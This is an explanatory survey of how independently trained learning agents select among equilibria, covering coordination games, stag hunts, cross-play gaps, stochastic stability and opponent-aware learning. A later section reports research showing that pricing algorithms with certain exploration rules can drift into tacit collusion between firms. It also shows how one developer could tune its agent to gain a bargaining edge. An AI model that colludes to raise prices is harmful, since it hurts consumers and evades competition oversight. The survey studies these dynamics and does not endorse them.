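# Path dependence and equilibrium selection among independently trained agents

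## Games with several equilibria and agents trained apart

Many coordination problems have more than one stable outcome. Traffic can keep to the left or to the right, and once everybody keeps to one side, no single driver does better by switching. Equilibrium selection is the process by which a group reaches one of these outcomes. The process is path dependent if the outcome depends on starting conditions or early events as well as on the rules and rewards. Economists and philosophers developed both ideas for human societies, but the ideas now also apply to software agents that learn how to act, because agents from different makers have begun to interact. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the driverless cars of Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which are built by separate companies but have to share a road, and coding software such as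 Cursor, where language models from several providers work on the same program.

### Games, equilibria and conventions

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do as well as on its own actions. The participants are called players, and a player's payoff is a number that measures how well it does. A strategy is a player's full plan of action. Researchers who train artificial agents usually speak of a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

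Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to their own left or their own right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and get 1 each; otherwise they block each other and get 0. "Both left" and "both right" are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin to choose a side. Either side then works half the time, so neither driver can gain by choosing differently, but each expects only 0.5.

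The payoffs favour neither left nor right, so no one could work out from a complete payoff table which side people drive on in Japan. Today about 165 countries and territories keep right and 75 keep left, for historical reasons. *Why Do Some Countries Drive on the Left Side of the Road?* traces part of the move to the right to wagons without a driver's seat, whose drivers rode the left rear horse and wanted to be near the middle of the road. Much later, Henry Ford put the steering wheel of the Model T on the left. People still keep right even though the wagons are gone. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes this pattern, in which choices made under temporary conditions can outlast those conditions.

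A rule such as "keep right" is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, and following it helps only if the others follow it too. In the philosopher David Lewis's standard 1969 analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises it, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it persists because nobody has reason to deviate while the others conform. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects when there is more than one. In Young's example of two conventions meeting, New South Wales and Victoria each had a workable railway gauge, but the gauges differed, so trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch.

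### Equal, unequal and contested equilibria

How much equilibrium selection matters depends on the game. The table gives the payoffs of three standard two-player games from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with the first player's payoff first.

| Game (first option, second option) | Both take the first | Both take the second | Choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant meeting (Luigi's, Fabio's) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
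| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0 for the stag hunter, 1 for the hare hunter |
| Battle of the sexes (Luigi's, Fabio's) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The restaurant meeting has the same structure as the driving game. The players want the same thing and the two equilibria are equally good, so they only need to pick the same one.

In the stag hunt the players still have a common interest, but one equilibrium is better for both. A group can get stuck at the worse one because hunting stag alone earns nothing, while hunting hare is safe. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hunt stag too. Hunting hare is an equilibrium but not a convention in the full sense. The philosopher Seumas Miller pointed out that a hare hunter gets 1 whatever the other player does, and so has no stake in the other also hunting hare.

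The battle of the sexes is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players want to meet, but each prefers a different restaurant. Each gets 2 for meeting at their favourite, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for not meeting. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises and goes to their favourite with probability 2/3. This treats the players alike, but they meet only four times in nine, and each expects 2/3, less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the restaurant they like less. If both could see the same coin toss and used it to choose the restaurant, each would average 3/2, but agents trained separately have no shared coin unless someone supplies one.

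### Learning to pull the same lever

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game that makes the selection problem easy to compute. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten identical levers. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. Both players choosing the same lever is an equilibrium, and all ten of these equilibria are equally good.

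The ten levers are identical, with no labels or history, so a player has no basis for choosing one over another. If one lever were painted red, both players might choose it because it stands out. Game theorists call such an option a focal point. The classic illustration is the question of where two friends who have lost each other in New York should look.

Artificial agents can learn the game through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents it as a framework for making sequences of decisions under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. An agent starts with a more or less random policy, acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes the policy so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's numerical weights.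 A policy that no longer learns is called frozen, though it can still respond to what it observes.

The usual way to train agents for a game is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with a partner that learns in the same run. Suppose both players begin by pulling each lever about a tenth of the time. A lever's expected payoff to one player is the probability that the other player pulls it. If the second player happens to pull lever 7 with probability 0.12, and each of the others slightly less than a tenth of the time, lever 7 is the best choice for the first player, who learns to pull it more often. That raises its value to the second player, and the small lead grows until both pull lever 7 every time and score 1.0. If the second player had happened to favour lever 4 instead, both would have ended on lever 4. A lever's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies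 from which training ends at that lever.

The accidental lean comes from the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the actions the agent tries. Hu and colleagues trained agents by the same method with 30 seeds on a variant of the game in which one lever gives a reward of only 0.9. They computed each policy update exactly instead of estimating it from sampled pulls, so only the starting policy should differ between runs. The self-play pairs received 1.0 in training but failed with partners from other runs.

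Cross-play means testing agents together after training them in separate runs with no contact. Suppose two players of the game with ten equal levers come from different runs, and training is equally likely to end on any lever. Both runs end on lever 1 with probability 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, and the same is true of each of the other nine levers, so the players' expected score is 10 × 1/100 = 0.1. Players trained together, which have adapted to each other, score 1.0. With two options instead of ten, the expected score for players from different runs is 0.5. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right to avoid each other. Robots from different runs would crash half the time.

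The 0.1 figure assumes that training is equally likely to end on each lever. If a method's runs end on lever k with probability p(k), two agents trained separately by that method match with probability equal to the sum of p(k)² over all levers. For example, if a quirk of the software sends 40 percent of runs to lever 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other levers, the agents match about 20 percent of the time, twice as often as before, even though they never trained together. The learning rule, which is the general training method that turns a game into a policy, can therefore partly determine which equilibrium is selected.

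Zero-shot coordination is coordination, without further training, with a partner that an agent has not trained with or encountered before. In the usual set-up, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes it, the parties agree on a learning rule but cannot agree on seeds. Each party trains separately, and the resulting agents are then paired in cross-play. Treutlein and colleagues treat the problem as a case of equilibrium selection between equally optimal policies, and add that in other games the players may also disagree about which equilibrium they want. Their paper, like most work on zero-shot coordination, covers games of common interest, so evidence about mixed-motive games has to come from elsewhere.

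### Two senses of "independent"

The literature uses "independent" in two senses, one of which refers to a type of algorithm. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) defines *independent learners* as agents that each treat all the others as part of the environment and learn only from their own observations. These agents may well learn side by side in the same game, in which case each one's environment keeps shifting as the others change. In independent Q-learning, every agent keeps its own estimates of what each action is worth, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that these estimates depend on what the other agents were doing during training. In the 2021 paper's experiments, the independent agents even shared a single neural network.

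In the other sense, agents are independent if they come from separate training runs and never influenced each other, whatever algorithm each run used. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses both senses in one sentence, which reports training "10 independent agent pairs in self-play using independent Q-learning". The two agents in each pair adapted to each other throughout training, but the ten pairs had no contact. Here, "independently trained" has only this second meaning, so agents that learned side by side count as co-trained even when the name of their algorithm begins with "independent".

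For language models, it is less obvious what counts as a separate run, since a model can play a game from a written description without any training on it. When a model writes out a complete policy as computer code, Hayler and colleagues treat each generation as the counterpart of a training run, so two programs generated separately count as two runs even if the same model wrote both. When a model instead picks its moves one at a time, they concede that the distinction is less clear, and they call it self-play if two instances of the same model play with the same prompt.

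### The cross-play matrix

Researchers record cross-play in a table with a row for each run that supplies the first player and a column for each run that supplies the second. In an invented example for the ten levers, runs A and C both happened to end on lever 3, and run B ended on lever 7.

| First player from | Second player from A (lever 3) | Second player from B (lever 7) | Second player from C (lever 3) |
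|---|---|---|---|
| A (lever 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B (lever 7) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C (lever 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the self-play scores, and their mean is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, and their mean is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/6, or about 0.33. The self-play–cross-play gap is the first mean minus the second, here about 0.67. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the general formula. With S runs, and J(i, j) for the average score when run i supplies the first player and run j the second,

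gap = (1/S) Σ J(i, i) − (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ J(i, j), where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j.

The expected gap for the ten levers is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, which the invented matrix understates. Three runs cannot produce the expected cross-play mean of 0.1. All three end on different levers with probability 0.72, which gives a mean of 0; exactly two agree with probability 0.27, which gives 0.33; and all three agree with probability 0.01, which gives 1. Only the average over many such experiments would be near 0.1. Wolski and colleagues found a similar problem in a much harder game, where cross-play scores fell into clusters, so a small number of seeds can miss some of them. Ten runs fill 90 off-diagonal cells, but the sample is still only ten runs, and one badly trained agent lowers the score in 18 of those cells.

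A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores can have causes other than conflicting conventions. Gessler and colleagues identify two others, poor training and policies that are brittle in unfamiliar situations. In the lever game, every pair scores 1.0 in self-play, which rules out poor training, and the agents observe nothing before they act, which rules out brittleness. A gap there can only come from conflicting conventions. In their Button Game, the gap comes from brittleness alone. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so the other player, Bob, can guess correctly with any partner. Yet the ten self-play pairs failed when the researchers mixed them, because each Bob had learned what a few bulbs meant and had never seen the others light up. A Bob trained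 with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

### Starting point, partner and early history

"History matters" can mean three things for learning agents, and each needs a different experiment. The first is that the starting point matters, so different seeds lead to different equilibria even when the game and learning rule are the same. Repeated training runs test this directly, and the lever game is a clear example.

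The claim that an agent's training partner affects which equilibrium it learns is separate from the claim that its starting point does. If an agent starts with a slight lean towards lever 3 but trains with a frozen partner that always pulls lever 7, only lever 7 earns a reward, and the agent learns to pull it. A prediction based on the agent's starting point would be wrong. Ordinary self-play cannot separate the two influences, because a new seed changes both players. The experiment has to hold the agent's seed fixed, change the partner, and test the resulting agents with the same third party.

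The remaining claim is that early events can settle what everybody does later in a population whose agents keep meeting and adjusting. Young models human conventions as the product of many accumulated precedents. If enough of the first encounters go one way, newcomers find a precedent and follow it. Researchers can test this by starting the same population many times, altering a few early encounters, and checking whether the later convention changes. A convention can also change if a neighbouring population has enough influence. Canada gave up driving on the left in the 1920s to ease traffic with the United States, and Sweden switched to match its neighbours in 1967.

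The third claim applies only to agents that can still adjust to one another. Frozen policies with no memory of past encounters will keep succeeding or failing in the same pairings, however often they meet. Language models fall in between, because their weights may be frozen but a record of earlier encounters can remain in the prompt and change what they do next.

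## Theory: how starting points, learning rules and noise select an equilibrium

The ten levers are interchangeable, so no theory can predict which one a pair of learners will settle on. The equilibria of the stag hunt differ in ways a theory can use, because one has a higher payoff and the other is safer. The payoffs used from here on make the choice harder than those in the earlier table. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0.

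Suppose a player thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4p, and hunting hare has a payoff of 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 3/4. A player who is 70 percent sure the partner will hunt stag should hunt hare, even though both players would do better if they both hunted stag.

### Two starting points, two outcomes

Imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs, with a share x of them hunting stag. A stag hunter earns 4x on average, a hare hunter earns 3, and the population average is 4x² + 3(1 − x). In the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds that average:

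dx/dt = x[4x − 4x² − 3(1 − x)] = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

The factor x(1 − x) is positive as long as both strategies are present, so the sign of 4x − 3 determines whether x rises or falls. At x = 0.8 the rate of change is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. The share of stag hunters rises, which makes stag more rewarding, and it passes 99 percent after about 5 units of time. At x = 0.7 the rate is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.042, and the share drops below 1 percent after about 3.8 units. A population at exactly 0.75 would stay there, but any small deviation would grow. Starting shares above 0.75 form the basin of attraction of all-stag, and those below it form the basin of all-hare. If a seed draws the starting share uniformly between 0 and 1, three runs in four end at hare.

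Biologists use this equation to model reproduction, but it also describes some learning algorithms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of cross-learning, in which an agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the payoff it just received. Let x now be one agent's probability of hunting stag, α the step size, and u(S) and u(H) the payoffs of stag and hare, scaled between 0 and 1. With probability x the agent hunts stag, and x rises by α·u(S)(1 − x). With probability 1 − x it hunts hare, and x falls by α·u(H)x. The expected change is αx(1 − x)(u(S) − u(H)), which has the replicator form. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that as the step size shrinks, the learning process follows the equation over any fixed stretch of time.

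Two learners with separate policies need two equations. If the first hunts stag with probability x and the second with probability y, then x rises when y is above 0.75, and y rises when x is above 0.75. Suppose the first learner starts at 0.6 and the second somewhere above 0.75. The first drifts towards stag while the second drifts towards hare, and the outcome depends on which of them crosses 0.75 first. Solving the equations shows that the pair ends at stag only if the second learner starts above about 0.87. The same first learner, from the same seed, can therefore end at either equilibrium depending on where its partner starts.

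### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for comparing equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, as all-stag does here. Risk dominance compares what each player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A player who leaves all-stag for hare loses 4 − 3 = 1, and a player who leaves all-hare for stag loses 3 − 0 = 3. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, which here is all-hare, with 3 × 3 = 9 against 1 × 1 = 1 for all-stag.

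A quicker test for risk dominance in a symmetric two-action game is to compare the average payoff of each action when the partner is equally likely to choose either. Here stag yields an average of 2 and hare yields 3, so hare is the safer choice. With the payoffs in the earlier table, where hunting stag together yielded 2 and hunting hare yielded 1, both products equal 1 and neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

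Both criteria depend only on the payoff table, not on how agents learn. Under the replicator equation, the outcome also depends on the starting point, so neither criterion predicts it in general. A population that starts at 0.8 goes to stag, and one that starts at 0.7 goes to hare. To get the same prediction from every starting point, theorists had to add something to the process.

### Adding errors

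Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added errors that never stop. In their model, more successful strategies spread among a finite number of players, but in every period some players may also change strategy at random. Peyton Young published a related model the same year, in which agents respond to a random sample of recent play and occasionally make a mistake.

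Ten players in a stag hunt illustrate the argument. In each round, every player picks the wrong animal with probability ε, independently of the others. The players then revise their choices one at a time in random order, each choosing the better reply to the other nine, until nobody wants to change.

If all ten players start by hunting stag and two switch to hare by mistake, a remaining stag hunter still sees seven of the nine others (78 percent) hunting stag. It stays with stag, and the two mistaken players come back. After three errors, it sees only six of nine (67 percent). If a stag hunter is then the first to revise, it switches to hare and the rest follow. If all ten start by hunting hare, six mistaken stag hunters are too few to move the group, because a hare hunter sees only six of nine hunting stag. With seven, a hare hunter sees seven of nine and may join them, and then the group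 can move to stag.

Leaving all-stag therefore takes 3 simultaneous errors, and leaving all-hare takes 7. The probability that three particular players all err in the same round is ε³, and for seven players it is ε⁷. There are 120 ways to choose three players out of ten and also 120 ways to choose seven, so leaving all-stag is roughly 1/ε⁴ times as likely as leaving all-hare. At an error rate of 1 percent, that is 100 million times as likely. As ε goes to zero, the share of time that the group spends at all-hare goes to one, wherever it started, which makes all-hare the only stochastically stable state.

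Mailath and colleagues proved the general version for two-action games in which the players have symmetric roles and each would lose by being the only one to leave either equilibrium. In a large population, the long-run equilibrium is the risk-dominant one. They also found that if both strategies have the same worst-case payoff, the long-run equilibrium is the one that pays more. Suppose two friends get 2 each for meeting at a good restaurant, 1 each for meeting at a mediocre one, and 0 for missing each other. The good restaurant is the better choice for anyone who thinks the friend is more than one-third likely to go there, so fewer errors are needed to reach that equilibrium than to leave it.

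Errors cannot select between keeping left and keeping right, however, because leaving either convention takes the same number of errors. Both are therefore stochastically stable, as are all ten levers. For arbitrary conventions like these, the theory predicts only that a population would spend equal time at each over an unlimited period.

### How long the long run is

The same ten-player process also gives the waiting times.

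| Error rate | Average rounds to leave all-stag | Average rounds to leave all-hare | Long-run share of time at all-stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 330,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 12,000 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.001 | 12 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

As errors become rarer, the long-run prediction becomes sharper but takes longer to come true. At an error rate of 1 percent, a group that begins at all-stag has about a 92 percent chance of still being there after 1,000 rounds. Over that horizon, the group's history determines what it does, although the result about the limit is also correct. Theorists who stress errors and theorists who stress history mostly disagree about which horizon matters.

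Larger groups take longer to leave all-stag. With 100 players, it takes 25 simultaneous errors, so at an error rate of 1 percent the average wait is about 10²⁷ rounds. The wait in years also depends on how fast the agents play. If the ten players meet once a day and err once in a thousand choices, they hunt stag for about 33,000 years on average before switching. Software agents that play 1,000 rounds a second would switch in a little over three hours, but would then take nearly 900 million years to return to stag. A wait long enough to make the theory irrelevant for villagers may therefore be short for software, provided that the software keeps learning and making errors. Training often reduces exploration over time, and the group stays at its current equilibrium once the errors stop.

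The waits are also shorter if players respond only to a few neighbours. A handful of errors can then convert one neighbourhood, which converts the next, so a large part of the population doesn't have to err at once. *Adversarial Scheduling Analysis of Game Theoretic Models of Norm Diffusion* (2008) shows that in Young's model of how norms spread, convergence time grows only in proportion to the population on networks made up of sufficiently close-knit groups.

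Which equilibrium is selected can also depend on whether the errors become rare first or the population becomes large first. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* reviews a case where the two orders give opposite results. If the population is fixed at a large enough size and the error rate then goes to zero, everybody ends up on the efficient strategy. If the error rate is fixed, however low, and the population is large enough for that rate, only a small fraction plays the efficient strategy in the long run.

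*Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies these ideas to populations of AI agents. It argues that a rare sequence of mutations can carry a population to a selfish type even if the population would repel any small group of newcomers, and suggests that stochastic stability may therefore be a better model of how such populations evolve over the medium run. The figures above make this plausible for small or loosely connected groups with frequent errors. The medium run is far too short for it to apply to a hundred agents that all respond to one another and seldom err.

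### Learners that keep exploring

The analysis so far assumes that every error is equally likely. In many learning algorithms, though, an exploring agent is less likely to try an action the more payoff it would lose. Garrido-Merchán works through an example using a stag hunt in which hunting stag together yields 4, hunting hare yields 3, and hunting stag alone yields 1 instead of 0. The agents use log-linear learning. At each step, one of the two agents revises its choice, picking each action with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where the payoff is calculated against the other agent's current action. As β increases, the choice goes from close to random to nearly always the better reply.

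At β = 0.5, both agents hunt stag 26 percent of the time and both hunt hare 43 percent of the time. At β = 2, these shares are 11.5 and 85 percent. At β = 10, both hunt hare 99.995 percent of the time, even though that equilibrium is worth 3 and the stag equilibrium is worth 4.

The pair leaves stag more easily than hare because agents make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff. When both hunt stag, an agent that tries hare loses 1. When both hunt hare, an agent that tries stag loses 2. The odds of finding the pair at hare rather than stag are therefore exp(β) to 1, or about 22,000 to 1 at β = 10. If the payoff for hunting stag alone were 0, as in the running example, an agent that tried stag when both hunted hare would lose 3, and the odds would be exp(2β) to 1.

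Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent learners with persistent exploration select the equilibrium that best withstands the partner's mistakes, and that more samples, a larger network or a better learning rate will not change this. These learners are "independent" only in the algorithmic sense. The conclusion holds for this learning rule over an unlimited run. A pair that starts at stag with β = 10 takes about 44,000 revisions on average to leave, so a shorter training run would usually end at stag.

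Learning automata, which are simple learners that keep a probability for each action, may also end up hunting hare because of what a player loses when the other deviates. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) notes this, citing earlier results.

### Rules that move the boundary

A different learning rule can also change the outcome, even without errors, by moving the boundary between the basins. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) studies a stag hunt in which stag together pays 5, hare pays 3 and stag alone pays 0. The boundary is at a stag probability of 0.600 under the ordinary replicator equation and about 0.430 under a Bayesian version. Most starting points therefore lead to stag under the Bayesian rule, even though the payoffs are the same and hare is still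 risk-dominant. Risk dominance does not reliably predict where learners end up unless one also knows how they learn.

The learning rate can also affect which equilibrium agents reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. One equilibrium for patient players is grim trigger, in which they cooperate until somebody defects. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses a simplified version of a reinforcement learning algorithm in this game and proves that grim trigger's basin covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points. For suitable payoffs, if players are patient enough and explore little enough, a learning rate below one gives a larger basin than a learning rate of one, which completely replaces the old estimates at each update.

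Attitudes to risk have a more direct effect. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion in a multi-step stag hunt. The least risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. When the researchers made a partner behave erratically, the stag hunters lost much of their return and the hare hunters lost little. The hare hunters' payoff barely depended on the partner, so their small loss is not evidence that they had learned to coordinate with strangers.

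When agents make errors, long-run selection again depends on which equilibrium is harder to leave. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that consider risk as well as average payoff. The equilibrium that is harder to leave is the stochastically stable one, and the agents' attitude to risk partly determines how hard each is to leave.

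### Exploring more when payoffs are low

All of this assumes that a player's chance of trying something new depends on the cost of doing so or is the same everywhere. Suppose that it depends on how satisfied the player is. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, analysed a rule of this kind for games played in a single step. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extended it to games that continue indefinitely, where the situation changes with the players' actions and later payoffs count for less than earlier ones. Each player has a belief about how the others behave. Learning proceeds in long blocks called epochs, and each epoch has four steps:

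1. The players play with fixed policies and record what they see. They may observe the others' actions directly or only through a noisy signal, such as their own payoffs.
2. Each player decides at random whether to run a statistical test this time. The test checks whether the player's belief about the others is close to how they actually behaved.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new belief at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but with a small probability draws a new one anyway, and this is the exploration. A player that did not test keeps its belief.
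4. Each player switches to a policy that is nearly the best reply to its current belief, with a little randomness left in.

The probability of exploring in step 3 is ξ^f(V), where V is the value that the player expects from its policy given its belief, f is an increasing function that the designer chooses, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. Because ξ is less than 1, players explore less when they expect a higher value.

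In the running stag hunt, let f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1, and ignore the small amount of randomness in the policies. After passing a test, a player explores with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 if both hunt stag, and with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 if both hunt hare. One player's exploration can end the arrangement, because its new behaviour can make the other player's belief fail the next test, and the other player then draws a new belief too. The pair is therefore about ten times as likely to leave hare as to leave stag in any epoch. With ξ = 0.01 it is a hundred times as likely. As ξ goes to zero, the long-run share of time spent at stag goes to one, so this rule selects stag, whereas log-linear learning selects hare in this game.

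Wang and Wu's first theorem shows that, in general, the stochastically stable outcomes are the approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest transformed value, f(V), across the players. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Beliefs that do not match behaviour keep failing their tests, so they cannot last, and only approximate equilibria remain. The player with the lowest transformed value is the most likely to explore, so an outcome lasts longest when that player is as well off as possible.

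A player can gain bargaining power through its choice of f. In the battle of the sexes, each player gets 2 at their favourite restaurant and 1 at the other's. If both use f(V) = V, the lowest value is 1 at either restaurant, so the rule does not select between them. Now let the first player use f(V) = V/4 while the second keeps f(V) = V. The transformed values are 0.5 and 1 at the first player's favourite, and 0.25 and 2 at the second player's. The learning process now selects the first player's favourite, where the minimum is higher. By exploring more readily at every payoff, the first player makes any arrangement it dislikes unstable. A developer who could choose f for its own agent would have a reason to make the agent explore more readily, but the advantage would disappear if every developer did so.

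### Memory and collusion between firms

Wang and Wu's other two theorems concern repeated games in which the players remember the last L public signals. Their second theorem is that a longer memory never lowers the minimum transformed value that the process selects, if the learning parameters stay the same. Players that remember L + 1 signals can ignore the oldest one and do everything that they did with L, so all the old candidates are still available and the best candidate cannot be worse than before.

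The third theorem applies this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, the price is 12 minus total output, and output is in whole units. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If both produce 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18, the most they can make together. But a firm that produces 4 while the other produces 3 earns 20.

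If the game repeats, the firms can sustain the higher profit by threatening that both will go back to producing 4 for a set number of rounds after any sign of overproduction. A firm that cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round would only cancel the gain, so the punishment has to last at least two rounds, and the firms have to care enough about future profits. Producing 4 forever and producing 3 under this threat are both equilibria of the repeated game.

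Wang and Wu measure collusion with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit, here 16, and 1 at the maximum average profit, here 18. If the firms are patient, remember enough rounds, observe output accurately and use a common exploration function, the learning parameters can be set so that every stochastically stable outcome has an index above 0. If the firms also have identical costs, and an equal division of output can yield the maximum joint profit, as it can in the example, the index can be made arbitrarily close to 1. No firm needs an instruction to maximise joint profit. The least profitable firm earns less at the competitive outcome, so it explores more there and disrupts that outcome more often.

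Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but the conditions are demanding. The firms need a model of the game, and they have to begin and end their epochs together and restart the game repeatedly to collect data. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with memory. Like the 1993 results, the theorem describes a limit. As ξ shrinks, exploration becomes rarer and the tests need more data, so the epochs get longer and moves between equilibria become less frequent. The result explains how ordinary-looking exploration rules could favour collusion, but simulations are needed to test whether pricing algorithms without these aids do the same.

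### Taking the partner's learning into account

Another approach is to steer the learners towards a chosen equilibrium early on, rather than wait for rare errors to move them there. It builds on policy gradient methods, in which an agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own expected payoff. Ordinary policy gradient methods treat the partner as fixed at each step, even though the partner is also learning. Opponent-aware methods also account for how the agent's behaviour will change what the partner learns.

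Suppose that both players hunt stag with probability 0.7. If the first player treats its partner as fixed, raising its own stag probability changes its payoff at a rate of 4 × 0.7 − 3 = −0.2, so it moves towards hare. But the partner learns from what the first player does. If the partner's step size is 0.05, each unit of increase in the first player's stag probability raises the partner's next stag probability by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The first player's payoff rises by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 per unit of increase in the partner's probability, so its influence on the partner adds 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56. The partner's own drift towards hare lowers the direct effect from −0.2 to −0.24. The total is +0.32, so a first player that accounts for its partner's learning hunts stag more. If both players look one step ahead in this way, the tipping point for equal starts falls from 0.75 to about 0.64, and a pair that starts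 at 0.7 ends at stag.

*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) studies an existing algorithm of this type, Meta-MAPG, which adds two corrections to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term accounts for how it affects the partner's. The own-learning term is zero at an equilibrium, but the peer-learning term generally is not, so it can change the size of the region from which learning reaches that equilibrium.

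Whether the region grows depends on a condition Shcherbinin and colleagues call local alignment. For small displacements from the target equilibrium in any direction, the change in the correction must push back towards the target. Formally, the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 must be negative, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the correction at the target. The ordinary gradient already pulls nearby policies in with some strength μ. A correction with pull m and weight λ raises the total to μ + λm, and as long as λ is small, the radius within which their proof guarantees convergence grows in proportion. The chance of entering the basin rises if some starting policies lie in the added region. Where the correction points away from the target, there is no such guarantee.

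In a stag hunt with 441 starting points on a grid, ordinary policy gradient reached stag from 27.0 percent of them and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 percent. The gain came from the peer-learning term. Over 100 matched seeds, that term alone gave 42 percent, the same as the full algorithm, while the own-learning term alone gave 27 percent, the same as the ordinary method. Larger updates did not explain the gain, since the ordinary method still reached stag from only 27.2 percent of starting points when its updates were scaled to the same average size. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperative outcomes rose from 8 percent to 32 percent with the peer-learning term alone and to 37 percent with both terms. The researchers did not measure the alignment condition directly, but on the stag hunt grid the first correction pointed mostly towards the cooperative corner, and every starting point that led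 to stag under the ordinary method also did so under Meta-MAPG.

Leaving the peer-learning term on can shift where learning settles away from the original game's equilibrium, because the term does not vanish there. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose using it early and then reducing it to zero. If the policies are inside the target's guaranteed region by then, and stay there, ordinary policy gradient brings them to the target equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this schedule reached stag in 42.5 percent of 80 runs, about the same as the 41.25 percent with the term left on.

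With neural networks the effect nearly disappeared. In a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks have to share the work in a kitchen, agents with only the peer-learning term had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the ordinary method. But the median for both was zero, and one of the 25 peer-learning runs scored 117, which accounts for almost all of the 4.77. When the correction was switched off at a fixed time, no agents learned successfully in 25 runs. Shcherbinin and colleagues call the signal fragile, and the evidence for basin entry rests on the small games.

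The method also assumes that the partner will learn. If the partner is frozen and hunts stag 70 percent of the time, the supposed benefit of 0.56 does not exist. An agent that hunts stag to encourage such a partner earns 2.8 on average, compared with 3 from hunting hare.

### From joint learning to agents trained apart

The clearest results come from games with very few actions, because researchers can map the basins of attraction or count the errors needed to move between them. In larger games, Garrido-Merchán notes, finding the stochastically stable outcomes requires searching over all combinations of strategies, and the computation grows exponentially. Predicting from samples which convention agents will reach under a given learning rule remains an open problem. The theorems also assume that we know how every agent learns, but a developer seldom knows this about a competitor's system.

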